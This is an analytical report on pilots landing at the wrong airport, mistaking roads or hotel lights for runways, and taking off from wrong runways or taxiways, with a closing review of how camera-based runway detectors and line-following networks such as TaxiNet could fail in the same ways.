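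Downtown's runway is 100 feet wide and Branson's is 150. Seen end-on, Downtown's would span 0.063 degrees from 15 nautical miles away, and Branson's would span 0.071 degrees from 20. The difference is about half the finest detail that a person with normal eyesight can make out, so the runways could not have been told apart by width.

The flight actually came from the northeast, and the crew saw the runways more from the side. From that angle, Downtown's runway would have looked about 70% as long as Branson's. The crew could in principle have seen that difference, but the captain had never flown to Branson and the first officer had landed there only once, so they had little basis to judge how long the runway should look.

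Branson's runway lighting may have made the airport harder to recognize. To save money, the tower controller normally kept the runway edge lights off until he heard that an aircraft was coming. He said he turned them on after a call at 18:00:10. The crew had already been matching lights to their maps for several minutes, but they did not report seeing the airport until almost three minutes after the call. If the controller's account is right, the edge lights were on when the crew made that report.

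Two other differences could have alerted the crew. Branson's runway has a PAPI and Downtown's runway 12 has no such guidance, but the crew had not discussed lighting in their briefing. Southwest later added runway lighting to its briefings for visual approaches. Downtown is also lower, with a touchdown elevation of 940 feet (287 metres) rather than the 1,278 feet (390 metres) the crew had briefed. For roughly the last half-minute of the flight, the main altimeters would have shown an altitude below that of the intended runway.

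The captain realised the mistake only after touchdown, when he said "this ain't it". The crew braked as hard as they could and stopped about 300 feet (90 metres) from the end of the pavement.

### Delta 2845 at Ellsworth

On 7 July 2016, a Delta Air Lines Airbus A320 with 129 people on board was heading for runway 14 at Rapid City Regional Airport in South Dakota. It landed a few minutes after sunset on runway 13 at Ellsworth Air Force Base, about 6 miles (10 kilometres) to the northwest.

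The aircraft had arrived too high, so the crew asked to fly farther out before turning back toward the airport. This put Ellsworth between them and Rapid City. The captain had already reported the airport in sight, but the NTSB thinks he was probably looking at Ellsworth, given where the aircraft was.

Delta's airport notes warned that pilots could mistake one airport for the other, and the crew had discussed how close together the two were. The controller also told the crew to use caution for Ellsworth, "located six miles northwest of Rapid City Regional". The pilots misheard this as a routine report of their distance from the correct runway. By coincidence, Ellsworth was also about six miles from the aircraft. FAA rules called for the controller to give each airport's position relative to the aircraft, which would have shown that the destination was the farther one.

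The first officer asked the captain whether he had the right airport in sight. The captain answered, "I hope I do."

The first officer looked at his map and saw that the aircraft was on the line leading to the intended runway. But this didn't show which runway was ahead, because the aircraft was close to the extended centrelines of both. Checking distance or height would have been more useful. The correct approach passes Ellsworth at 4,900 feet (1,490 metres), about 1,600 feet (500 metres) above the base. But the captain switched off the autopilot, had the first officer clear the guidance display and descended at up to 1,200 feet a minute. The pilots recognised the mistake just before touchdown and decided it was safer to land.

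The Rapid City controller had been watching the flight on a radar display, but was entering traffic counts when it landed.

Unlike at Wichita and Branson, the wrong runway was much larger than the right one. Ellsworth's runway is 300 feet (91 metres) wide and Rapid City's is 150 feet (46 metres). Two minutes or so before landing, the aircraft was about 5 miles from Ellsworth and 11 from Rapid City, so the runway ahead looked more than four times as wide as the correct one would have, but the difference did not alert the pilots to their mistake.

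Other crews had also landed at Ellsworth by mistake, including a Northwest Airlines A319 in 2004 and a Hawker business jet in 2015. Of about 600 wrong-airport landings and near-landings that pilots voluntarily reported in the US over 20 years, six involved this pair of airports. The base told investigators that such confusion was fairly common, though controllers or crews usually caught it in time. The repeated mistakes suggest that the layout contributed to the error, not just one crew's poor checking.

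### The common pattern

| | Wichita, 2013 | Branson, 2014 | Rapid City, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended runway | McConnell 19L | Branson 14 | Rapid City 14 |
| Runway used | Jabara 18 | Downtown 12 | Ellsworth 13 |
| Length of runway used, compared with intended | 51% | 52% | 155% |
| Light | Night | Night | Dusk |
| Visibility | 10 miles | 10 miles | 10 miles |
| Apparent width of wrong runway, compared with right one | About 1.7 times, if McConnell's is 150 ft wide | 0.9 times | 4.4 times |

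In each case the crew reached the wrong airport first, and its runway pointed nearly the same direction as the intended one. The runway numbers differ by one or two, so the headings differ by roughly 10 or 20 degrees. A pilot who compared the compass with the planned heading might notice the difference, especially at Branson, but would have to allow for any wind correction.

All three crews also relied on the view outside once they had a runway in sight. The cases share this partly because investigators examine completed landings, which exclude crews that checked their position and turned away from the wrong airport. The cases are good evidence that a full position check would have prevented these landings, but not of how often pilots skip it.

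The NTSB's *Landing at the Wrong Airport*, a safety alert from March 2014, advises crews to confirm that they have the correct airport before reporting it in sight. Once a crew makes that report, a controller often clears the flight for a visual approach, as happened at Branson.

### The recommendations of 2015

In May 2015 the NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations about wrong-airport landings. *Destination confusion*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), lists the five cases that prompted them. Besides the Wichita and Branson landings, a US Air Force C-17 had landed at a small airport in Tampa, a Saab 340 airliner at Fairmont in West Virginia, and a Beech Bonanza at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Saab's crew landed on a 3,200-foot (975-metre) runway instead of the intended 7,000-foot (2,134-metre) one.

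In Recommendation A-15-9, the NTSB asked that controllers withhold landing clearance until the aircraft had passed every other airport that the crew might confuse with the destination. Flight Safety Foundation's *Correcting Wrong-Airport Landings* quotes the NTSB's reasoning that an early clearance makes human error more likely when other airports are nearby. At Wichita, the rule would have left the crew approaching Jabara without a clearance, which might have prompted them to call the tower.

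The rule would be harder to apply at an airport like Branson. The tower there had no radar, so the controller could have known that the flight had passed Downtown only by seeing it or asking the crew, and a crew that believed it was approaching the right airport might have given the wrong answer.

In Recommendation A-15-10, the NTSB wanted the altitude warning software to use the destination in the flight plan all the way to touchdown instead of reassigning the flight to another airport because of its path. This would correct the fault at Wichita, but it would not have helped at Branson, where both airports were below radar coverage.

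The fault was still present 14 months later, when Delta 2845 approached Ellsworth. The software switched to the rules for landing there and gave no alert. In May 2017 the NTSB still listed A-15-10 as open, with an "acceptable alternate response", meaning the FAA had proposed a different solution that the board expected to achieve the same aim once implemented.

The FAA has since introduced a more direct warning, the Approach Runway Verification tool, which alerts controllers when an aircraft lines up with the wrong runway, a taxiway or the wrong airport. The FAA (2024) lists M. Graham Clark Downtown, where the Southwest flight landed, among the first 13 airports covered. Since January 2026, the FAA's order for controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (2026), has required them to evaluate these alerts and act as needed.

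The FAA's *Arrival Alert Notices (AAN)* also cover airports where crews have a history of lining up with the wrong airport. These notices may have limited effect, since the crew that landed at Ellsworth had read and discussed a similar warning.

In a letter to Congress, the FAA (2020) described another change that lets controllers display extended runway centrelines on their screens. These lines should make it easier to spot an aircraft approaching the wrong parallel runway, but they would be less useful where two airports are almost in line. Delta 2845 was near the extended centreline for Rapid City when its crew contacted the tower, and the clearest sign of trouble came later, when the aircraft began to descend too soon.

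## Roads and highways mistaken for runways

The crews at Wichita, Branson and Rapid City landed on runways, but other crews have descended toward roads, a car storage yard and a hotel. This can be more dangerous than lining up with a taxiway, because a road outside the airport may have power lines and buildings around it, while the approach to a taxiway is usually about as clear of obstacles as the approach to the runway beside it.

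### Why a lit road resembles a runway

From a distance at night, a runway looks mainly like two parallel rows of white lights, and a straight road with lamps on both sides forms the same pattern. The FAA's *Aeronautical Information Manual* warns that pilots can mistake lights along a straight path, such as a road, or even the lights of a moving train, for runway and approach lights. A Flight Safety Foundation briefing note on the aviation safety website SKYbrary also lists brightly lit streets and parking lots. It reports that disorientation or visual illusions helped cause 21% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents. This figure includes all kinds of illusions, so the share involving roads is probably much smaller.

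Roads are usually longer than runways, but perspective hides much of the difference. The height of a flat strip in the pilot's view is proportional to 1/*a* − 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the distances to its near and far ends. A 5,000-metre stretch of road therefore looks only about 55% longer than a 2,500-metre runway from 6 kilometres away, and only 38% longer from 3 kilometres.

Width is also an unreliable guide, as at Wichita. Two rows of street lamps 20 metres apart, seen from 2 kilometres, look like the edge lights of a 45-metre runway seen from 4.5 kilometres. A pilot who mistakes a nearby road for a more distant runway is therefore likely to overestimate both distance and height.

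In dark surroundings, pilots cannot see houses or fields to judge scale, and any lit strip stands out, especially if the runway is unlit. General Aviation News (2023) describes a Cessna 172 pilot who tried several times but failed to switch on an airpark's runway lights by radio. She lined up with a road, realised her mistake and began a go-around, but hit power lines and was seriously injured.

### Investigated cases

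| Case | What the crew apparently took for the runway or its lights | Lowest height | Distance from the runway | What ended the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay, Australia, 1989 | A road | 170 ft (52 m) | Not given | The crew noticed the error |
| Kansas City, US, 1989 | Lamps at a car storage yard | About 75 ft (23 m) | 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 km) | A shout from the first officer, then a collision with power lines |
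| Adelaide, Australia, 2000 | Lights, probably on a highway | 320 ft (98 m) | 1.1 nautical miles (2 km) | No PAPI in sight, then an instrument check |
| Dublin, Ireland, 2007 | Lights on a hotel | 200 ft (61 m) above the hotel | About 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) | An order from the tower |
| Jaipur, India, 2016 | A road in daylight | 189 ft (58 m) | About 1.3 nautical miles (2.4 km) | Sight of the real runway and a ground proximity warning |

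On the night of 7 September 2000, the pilots of a Boeing 737 were following a radio beacon toward runway 05 at Adelaide. The approach course met the runway at an angle, so they expected to see the runway through the co-pilot's window. They came out of cloud at about 600 feet (180 metres), saw lights in that window and left the instrument approach to fly toward them.

The captain then asked whether the co-pilot could see the PAPI. He could not, and the captain's navigation display showed the aircraft well to the right of course. According to the ATSB, the aircraft was 0.4 nautical miles (740 metres) to the right of the runway centreline, and the lights were probably on the Anzac Highway. The runway had no approach lights to draw attention away from the highway's lamps. The ATSB attributed the error to expectation and argued that changing the surroundings or the task generally works better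 than telling crews to be careful.

The PAPI was more useful here than at Newark and Atlanta because a road several hundred metres from the runway has no PAPI beside it. At those two airports, the PAPI stood between the runway and the taxiway, so it could have belonged to either.

A pilot can mistake other lights for a PAPI. On 16 August 2007, an MD-83 with 118 people on board was approaching Dublin on a clear night when the co-pilot thought he saw the approach lights slightly to the left. He told the captain he had the PAPI in sight and steered toward it, but he was looking at the steady red warning lights on a 16-storey hotel. The aircraft was about 1,700 feet (520 metres) from the building, or roughly eight seconds away, when the go-around began.

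Ireland's air accident investigators, the AAIU, viewed the hotel from a helicopter at night and found that it closely resembled the approach lighting (*Synoptic Report No: 2009-010*, 2009). The hotel's warning lights met international standards, and 24 aircraft had made the same approach earlier without reported problems. The building's managers later changed the lights from steady to flashing. The AAIU said that risk assessments for lit projects near airports, including roads, should consider how the projects look to pilots at night.

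Gurney (2006), in *Tricks of Light*, describes a similar event in fog and suggests that street lights may have misled the airliner's crew. Some ran along the approach and others across it, like the centreline and crossbars of approach lights, and other lights nearby resembled a PAPI. An automatic obstacle warning sounded when the aircraft was at 480 feet (146 metres) and 2.2 nautical miles (4.1 kilometres) from the runway, and the crew began to climb within two seconds.

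On the night of 8 September 1989, a USAir Boeing 737 was approaching runway 27 at Kansas City in heavy rain. After the first officer reported the runway in sight, both pilots looked outside, most likely at a row of about seven lamps at a car storage yard. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Incident Report* (1990), the captain mistook the lamps for the flashing lights at the runway threshold, while the first officer mistook them for runway edge lights.

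The aircraft cut four power cables at a point where a normal descent would have kept it about 440 feet (130 metres) above the ground. Nobody was hurt. The FAA had disabled the altitude warning software in that area to limit false alarms, so it gave no alert.

An NTSB investigator later flew the approach by helicopter and easily distinguished the yard's lamps from the runway lights, but he knew where the runway was and flew on a clear night rather than in rain. Flying's *The Approach and Runway Lighting Patterns* instead attributes the confusion to street lights on an interstate highway. The NTSB's account is more reliable because its investigator photographed the lights along the approach path. The NTSB asked the FAA to collect pilots' reports of confusing lights near runways and to add warnings to approach charts.

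On 27 February 2016, an IndiGo Airbus A320 with 173 people on board was approaching runway 27 at Jaipur in haze, with the afternoon sun ahead. The captain mistook part of a road for the runway. The *Final Investigation Report on Incident of EGPWS Warning* by the Director Air Safety (NR), New Delhi, gives the road's width as 200 feet (61 metres), wider than the 45-metre runway. The road ran parallel to the runway, 380 metres to its left, and had traffic lights and a central divider. The report describes it as straight in one place and "not straight" in another, so the captain may have seen only a straight section. He had not flown to Jaipur for about two years and did not know about the road.

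The first officer was flying and said more than once that he could not see the runway, but the captain told him to keep descending. At 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) from the runway, the aircraft was at 480 feet (146 metres), about half the normal height. The road was closer than the runway threshold, so using it as a reference made the approach too low as well as misaligned.

The runway's ILS had no reported faults, but the crew did not use it as a check. If the aircraft was lined up with the road, a standard localizer needle would have been at its limit for roughly the last 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres).

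### Which cues a camera can still see

Traffic, bends, junctions and painted markings should help distinguish a road from a runway, but most of them are too small to see from far away. The table gives estimates for Bougacha and colleagues' sample camera on a 3-degree descent. A single object needs to cover at least one pixel, and a repeating pattern needs two pixels per repeat.

| Cue | Assumed size | Greatest distance at which the camera can show it | Width of a 45-metre runway at that distance |
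|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in a road | 20 m sideways | More than 6 km | Less than 7 pixels |
| Threshold stripes | 12 stripes across 45 m | 1.7 km | 24 pixels |
| Car | 1.8 m wide | 1.6 km | 25 pixels |
| Separate runway edge lights | 60 m apart | 1.4 km | 29 pixels |
| Separate street lamps | 35 m apart | 0.8 km | 49 pixels |
| Side road at a junction | 10 m wide | 0.5 km | 86 pixels |

The bend remains visible longest because perspective does not flatten sideways distances. Distances along the road appear about 19 times shorter than equal distances across it, so the lamps in each row blend together. At almost 9 kilometres, the same camera can still separate two rows that are 20 metres apart. Over most of the approach, it would show a lit road as two unbroken lines, without the lamp spacing that might identify it.

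These limits assume ideal conditions, and glare or haze would shorten the distances. Normal eyesight is about four times as sharp as this camera, so a pilot in clear air could use the same cues from about four times as far away. A sharper camera would also extend the distances, but only if the software did not shrink the picture before processing it.

Lamps and headlights can show up in an image even when they are much smaller than a pixel. Moving headlights are a strong sign of a road, but a detector that processes single images cannot use the movement. Colour is less dependable, because neighbouring lights can blend within a pixel. Older sodium street lamps are orange, but many newer LED lamps are white, like runway edge lights. Even a clear difference in colour may not be enough to prevent the mistake, since the NTSB describes the lamps that misled the crew at Kansas City as orange-beige.

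A junction can make a road look more like a runway at night, because a row of lamps along the side road may resemble a crossbar in the approach lights, as in Gurney's case.

### Road errors in detection research

No one seems to have published a count of how often a detector with a forward view mistakes a road, canal or field edge for a runway. Zouzou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, tested two general-purpose detectors on forward views from LARD, the runway dataset by Ducoffe and colleagues. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP) on 2,886 synthetic images, and used part of a separate set of 2,315 synthetic and real images to study uncertainty in the position of the predicted boxes. mAP is an overall measure and does not show what a detector mistook for a runway.

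Average precision can be perfect even when a detector mistakes roads for runways. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks all the boxes by confidence and measures what share are correct as the detector finds more of the labelled runways. A false box lowers the score only if it ranks above a correct one. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures with one runway each. The detector boxes every runway correctly with a confidence of at least 0.90, and also boxes a road in 200 pictures with a confidence of 0.80. Its average precision is perfect, but a confidence cut-off of 0.5 would keep all 200 road boxes.

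The original LARD dataset is also poorly suited to measuring these errors. Ducoffe and colleagues require a fully visible runway in every picture, so the dataset cannot be used to test what a detector does when only a road is in view. Their main task covers only clear daylight, which excludes street lamps at night. Each picture has only one labelled runway even if another is visible, so a correct box around the second runway would count as a false positive. A researcher therefore could not tell from the total number of false positives how many were roads.

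Bougacha and colleagues describe other work based on LARD, including studies of accuracy, resistance to attack and ways to explain a detector's decisions. They mention no breakdown of false positives by the kind of object mistaken for a runway.

Researchers who look for airports in satellite images have long known that roads can be mistaken for runways. Many older programs searched for long straight lines, which roads also have. *BARS* (2022), which presents a benchmark for marking runways in images, warns that rivers, roads and coastlines can degrade such methods. *Airport Detection Using End-to-End Convolutional Neural Network with Hard Example Mining* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar warning about roads, coastlines and mountain ridges. Neither paper gives an error count with its warning.

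Cai and colleagues trained a network to find whole airports in overhead images, concentrating the training on the image regions that produced the largest errors. A road that the network scored as an airport would therefore be more likely to appear again in training. They report that the method outperformed earlier airport detectors on images from Google Earth, but this overall comparison does not show how many errors involved roads.

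Their results would not carry over directly to a landing camera. They say the satellite images used for this task typically have a resolution of 8 to 60 metres per pixel. At 8 metres, a runway 45 metres wide and 2,500 metres long is about 6 pixels wide and 310 long. Bougacha and colleagues' sample camera, 6 kilometres away on a normal descent, would show the same runway about 7 pixels wide and only 14 high. The satellite image therefore shows the strip's length and ends in much more detail.

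Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchical Airport Detection Method Using Spatial Analysis and Deep Learning*, used a road map rather than a network to recognise roads. They divided built-up land around Beijing, in New Jersey and near Buenos Aires into blocks along mapped roads, then kept only blocks large and long enough to be airports. This reduced nearly a million blocks to 273, which they searched for aircraft in overhead images. After a second network checked the results, 94% of 760 detections were correct, leaving about 44 errors. These errors were false detections of aircraft, so they don't measure how often a network confuses roads with runways.

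A landing system that knew its own position could use a map to rule out roads in a similar way.

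## Takeoffs from the wrong runway: Comair 5191 and Singapore Airlines 006

Pilots approaching from the air can see several strips at once and have to choose among them. While taxiing for takeoff, they see mainly the pavement ahead and the signs and lights beside it. They can read the signs and painted markings, but the airport's layout is hard to make out. Nobody died in the mistaken landings described so far, but the wrong-runway takeoffs at Lexington in 2006 and Taipei in 2000 killed 132 people in total.

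### Comair 5191 at Lexington

On 27 August 2006, about an hour before sunrise, a Comair regional jet with 50 people on board was cleared to take off from runway 22 at Lexington, Kentucky. The crew used runway 26 instead and ran off the end. The first officer, who was flying, was the only survivor. Investigators never interviewed him, and his wife said he did not remember the accident, so what the pilots saw has to be inferred from the recorders.

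Runway 22 was 7,003 feet (2,135 metres) long and runway 26 only 3,501 feet (1,067 metres). According to the FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, the jet needed 3,744 feet (1,141 metres) to reach the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. Runway 26 was for light aircraft in daylight, and its edge lights had been out of use since 2001.

To reach runway 22, the crew had to follow taxiway A to the end of runway 26, cross that runway and continue. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) puts the holding lines for the two runways, where aircraft wait before entering, about 560 feet (171 metres) apart. An aircraft taxiing at 15 knots covers that distance in 22 seconds. The first officer had called runway 22 "a short taxi", so arriving at a runway quickly would not have seemed odd.

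Just past the first holding line, the yellow taxiway centreline split into three. The left branch led onto runway 26, the middle one to runway 22 and the right one to a closed part of taxiway A.

That closure was one week old. The airport had put barricades across taxiway A north of runway 26 and renamed connecting taxiway A5 to A. The crew's chart still showed the old layout, and their flight papers did not include the notice of the closure. The NTSB concluded that neither the outdated chart nor the missing notice was a factor, because the crew did not need the information to find runway 22.

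Two other regional jets had taken the same route minutes earlier and found the right runway. Two successes are weak evidence that the route was clear, for the same reason as the six correct landings at Newark. Investigators also found no reports of navigation problems from the whole week, which is somewhat better evidence, though crews may not report a wrong turn that they correct.

The times below come from the NTSB's record, except for the last point at which the crew could have stopped, which comes from the Flight Safety Foundation.

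| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:04:33 | The captain stops at the holding line for runway 26 |
| 06:05:15 | The first officer says they are ready, and the controller clears them for takeoff; neither names a runway |
| 06:05:24 | The aircraft crosses the holding line |
| 06:05:58 | The aircraft is lined up on a heading of 266 degrees, and the captain hands over the controls |
| 06:06:05 | Engine power increases |
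| 06:06:16 | The first officer says "weird with no lights", and the captain agrees |
| 06:06:24 | The captain calls 100 knots, about the last point at which they could stop on the runway |
| 06:06:31 | The captain calls for the nose to be raised, then says "whoa" |
| 06:06:33 | The aircraft hits an earth bank beyond the runway |

### The cues the crew passed

The aircraft stood at the holding line for about 50 seconds. From there, the pilots could have seen the sign for runway 26, the number 26 painted on the runway, the taxiway lights continuing on the other side, and the sign for runway 22 in the distance. After they turned onto runway 26, its markings showed a usable width of 75 feet (23 metres), half that of runway 22.

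The clearest warning was the compass heading. Both pilots had set the heading markers on their displays to 227 degrees, the direction of runway 22, but the aircraft was pointing almost 40 degrees to the right of that. Comparing the two headings would have revealed the error at Lexington, though not in most of the earlier cases, where the right and wrong surfaces were parallel. Neither pilot mentioned the difference on the cockpit recording.

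The missing lights were a weaker warning because the first officer had an explanation for them. He had landed at Lexington the night before, when the right-hand edge lights were out on part of runway 22, and during the briefing he said that lights were out "all over the place". The Newark crew similarly explained away the green lights of a taxiway. At Lexington, the remark about the missing lights during the takeoff roll came eight seconds before the last chance to stop.

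In an August 2007 recommendation letter, the NTSB attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look harder for evidence that supports a belief than for evidence against it. This differs slightly from expectation bias. The pilots probably never looked for the number 26 or did not take it in. They are unlikely to have misread it, because it was unambiguous.

The board also blamed conversation unrelated to the flight, which the rules forbid during taxiing. The only controller on duty had turned his back to the runways to record a traffic count. In his 17 years at Lexington, no airline aircraft had taken off from runway 26.

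The FAA later required a separate clearance for every runway crossing. It also required new markings before runway entrances, including dashed yellow lines on both sides of the taxiway centreline and the runway number in white on a red background. A study by the research organisation Mitre had found that these markings made pilots more aware of runways. The painted number is right next to the line that the pilot is following, so it is harder to miss than a sign at the side of the taxiway.

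The FAA reviewed wrong-runway departures from 1981 to 2006, for which it gives two different totals, 80 and 117. It found that the airports with the most events shared several features, including runway ends close together, a short distance from the terminal to the runway, and the use of a runway as a taxiway.

### Singapore Airlines 006 at Taipei

On the night of 31 October 2000, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 with 179 people on board was leaving Taipei for Los Angeles as a typhoon approached. The crew had clearance for runway 05L but began their takeoff on the parallel runway 05R, part of which was closed for construction. The plane struck construction equipment, and 83 people died.

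The crew knew about the closure. Hannon reports in FlightGlobal that the airline normally used runway 06, on the other side of the terminal, but the crew had asked for 05L because it was longer. They were therefore taking a less usual route, in heavy rain, with visibility of 450 metres along the runway and gusts up to 50 knots.

According to the report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council (2002), the aircraft taxied parallel to the runways on taxiway NP. At the end of NP, it should have turned right 90 degrees onto taxiway N1, passed the end of runway 05R and continued to 05L. Instead, it made a continuous 180-degree turn onto 05R.

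A row of green taxiway lights led around that turn. Taxiway N1 also had green lights, but they were much further apart. The stretch toward 05L should have had 16 lights, 7.5 metres apart, but it had only four, at 30, 55, 116 and 138 metres. Four days after the accident, investigators found that the first light past the turnoff was not working and the next was dim. If these two were in the same state on the night of the accident, the nearest bright light toward 05L was probably 116 metres away. The painted centreline of N1 also had a gap where it passed the end of 05R.

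The captain expected to reach the departure runway and followed the brighter path of lights. The Council listed what could have corrected him:

- The centreline lights on 05R were green, as on a taxiway.
- The edge lights of 05R were probably off. Investigators could not settle this completely.
- The two runways differed in width and in their arrangement of lights.
- A cockpit instrument called the para-visual display, which helps a pilot stay on the runway centreline in poor visibility, showed that the aircraft was not properly aligned with the localizer for 05L.

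Hannon reports that both first officers hinted that the captain should use the para-visual display, but he relied on what he could see outside. The Council's list of cues also includes the aircraft's heading, but that could have helped only during the taxi, when the aircraft should have stopped turning and continued straight along N1. Once the aircraft had lined up, the compass reading was correct for either runway.

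Nothing at the entrance to 05R warned crews that they could not take off there. International standards called for closure markings next to the construction area, but not at the near end of the runway. Aircraft were still using 05R as a taxiway, so the airport could not have blocked it off. The barriers stood around the construction further along, where the crew probably could not see them from the start of the runway. They were made of concrete, although the standards called for barriers that break on impact. The airport also had no stop bars, which are rows of red lights across a taxiway used to stop aircraft from proceeding.

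### The disagreement over causes

The Council listed factors as "probable causes" if they had operated in the accident or almost certainly had. Seven of the eight involved the pilots, and the other was the weather (Taipei Times, 2002). "Risks" included conditions that made the accident more likely but that investigators could not clearly show to have operated in it alone. The Council put the poor lighting, the missing stop bars and the lack of warnings under risks.

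The Singapore Ministry of Transport objected in *Singapore MOT's Comments to the Final Report of the Investigation* that the report was incomplete and played down systemic factors. According to a training handout from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2008), the ministry concluded that the airport's facilities were seriously inadequate and that accepted precautions could have prevented the accident.

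The Council wrote that the airport's shortcomings were not sufficient to make the crew lose track of where they were, while Singapore argued that better facilities would have prevented the accident. These positions can both be true, because a crew can make a mistake that is largely its own but that a row of red lights would have stopped.

The categories also obscure some agreement. According to one of the seven findings about the pilots, the captain's attention went to the lights leading onto 05R partly because they were so conspicuous, which is as much a fact about the airport as about him. The evidence supports treating the lights as a contributor, but how much they contributed is harder to judge without knowing how often other crews hesitated at the same turn.

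### A taxiway takeoff at Orlando, 2025

Crews can also make this mistake in daylight and good visibility. At about 9:30 a.m. on 20 March 2025, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 with 158 people on board began its takeoff on taxiway H at Orlando, Florida. AeroInside's *Southwest B738 at Orlando on Mar 20th 2025* (2025) reproduces weather reports of 10-mile (16-kilometre) visibility.

The NTSB's final report, summarised in AirlineGeeks' *NTSB: Pilot Error Led to Attempted Taxiway Takeoff*, says the crew had clearance to join runway 17R from taxiway H2. Before reaching the runway, they turned right onto taxiway H, which is parallel to it. The aircraft reached 66 knots. The first officer had been scanning the instrument panel when he felt the turn, and he needed a few seconds to say that they were on a taxiway. He called for the captain to stop at about the same time as the controller did.

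The crew did not notice the yellow centreline, the narrow pavement, the signs or the absence of a runway holding line. The airline's procedures required the captain to confirm the runway aloud, but he did not. He was steering accurately along a line on the wrong surface, and told investigators, "Maintaining the centerline required my full attention".

At Lexington, Taipei and Orlando, the crew turned onto the first plausible surface when the correct one was a little further on. In the wrong-airport landings, the crews likewise came to the wrong airport before the correct one. Taxiway takeoffs also happen at night. The crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 767 with 208 people on board began one at Singapore's Changi Airport at 2:25 a.m. on 12 July 2015, according to the Air Accident Investigation Bureau of Singapore's *Final Report* (2016).

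### What a centreline-following network perceives

Several research groups have worked on using cameras to steer aircraft along the ground. The best-known system is Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). A neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error *p*, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error *θ*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A separate controller then steers to reduce both errors.

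In the version studied in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), the steering command is proportional to the errors. Such a rule has the form

*φ* = −(*k*₁*p* + *k*₂*θ*),

where *φ* is the steering command and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. Nothing in the formula depends on which surface the line is on. An aircraft exactly on the centreline of taxiway H has *p* = 0 and *θ* = 0, as it would on runway 17R, and the system would keep it there.

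The research literature sometimes treats runways and taxiways as interchangeable. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* describes the system's goal as moving along a taxiway, but its safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within the runway. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), a simulated Cessna rolls along runway 04 at Grant County International Airport and must "stay on the taxiway". The inconsistency does not matter for testing how well a network follows a line, but it shows that identifying the surface is not part of the task. The network in that study receives pictures of only 8 by 16 pixels, far too few to show a runway number. The network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) sorts each picture into one of five ranges of cross-track error and one of three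 ranges of heading error, and none of the 15 combinations means "wrong surface".

This division of tasks is reasonable if another part of the system determines where the aircraft is. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), the network's output goes to separate localization and planning functions. It is dangerous to treat a small cross-track error as evidence that the aircraft is in the right place.

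### Following the line itself

Even on the correct surface, TaxiNet was unreliable. Fremont and colleagues ran it more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position, which was up to 8 metres from the centreline. To pass, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It passed in 55% of runs and left the runway in 9%.

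When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values, the aircraft always passed, so the network's errors caused all the failures. One cause of these errors was the aircraft's own shadow, which appeared in the image on clear afternoons. When the researchers turned shadows off in the simulator, performance at those times became steady.

The network also failed where another runway crossed the test runway and interrupted its markings, and the aircraft veered off completely there. The researchers trained a new network on a wider variety of images, including extra ones from around the crossing. This raised the pass rate to 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line at the crossing. The researchers called TaxiNet a simple prototype that nobody intended to put into service.

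Crossings and forks are also where crews choose the wrong surface. At Lexington the line divided into three, and a network that outputs one cross-track error cannot represent three lines to follow. Its output might correspond to one branch or to an average of several. Fremont and colleagues started each run with the aircraft on the correct runway, so their tests could not show whether the system would turn onto a wrong one.

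A line follower can also follow the wrong line. Aerossurance's *G-III Attempted Takeoff Using Runway Edge Lights as Centerline* (2016) describes a Gulfstream crew at Biggin Hill, near London, who lined up with the runway's edge lights at night in poor visibility, believing they were centreline lights. The runway had no centreline lights. A network trained to follow a row of lights could make the same error and output an alignment error of zero.

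### Telling runway lines from taxiway lines

A possible safeguard is a second network that checks what kind of surface the line is on. The main public source of images for this is AssistTaxi, which has more than 300,000 video frames of runways and taxiways. According to *ALINA* (2024), the frames come from two general aviation airports in Florida, Melbourne and Grant-Valkaria. The paper presents a program, also called ALINA, that labels taxiway lines by colour and shape, and tests it on 60,249 of these frames.

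Ganeriwala and colleagues tried to extend ALINA to runways by having it look for white paint instead of yellow, but it often labelled the horizon or other background as a runway line. They therefore proposed first running AssistNet, the small classifier described earlier. Its final version, which used cropped pictures at 400 by 225 pixels instead of 150 by 150, reached 99.5% accuracy. The remaining errors mostly involved faded or partly hidden taxiway markings.

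The 99.5% is probably too high, because it comes from the validation images, which the researchers also used to guide each round of improvements. With only two airports, the network could have learned to recognise particular stretches of pavement. A test at a third airport would show how much of the accuracy carries over.

An error rate of 0.5% per picture is also high for continuous use. At one picture a second, a two-minute taxi produces 120 pictures, which would give a 45% chance of at least one wrong answer if the errors were independent. Requiring several identical answers in a row would remove most isolated errors, but not those caused by a long stretch of worn paint.

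Even a perfect classifier would have caught only one of the three mistakes for certain:

| Check | Lexington | Taipei | Orlando |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft on a centreline? | Yes, no warning | Yes, no warning | Yes, no warning |
| Is the surface a runway or a taxiway? | Runway, no warning | Runway by its paint, taxiway by its green lights | Taxiway, warning |
| Does the heading match the assigned runway? | No, warning | Yes, no warning | Yes, no warning |
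| Does the position match the assigned runway? | No, warning | No, warning | No, warning |

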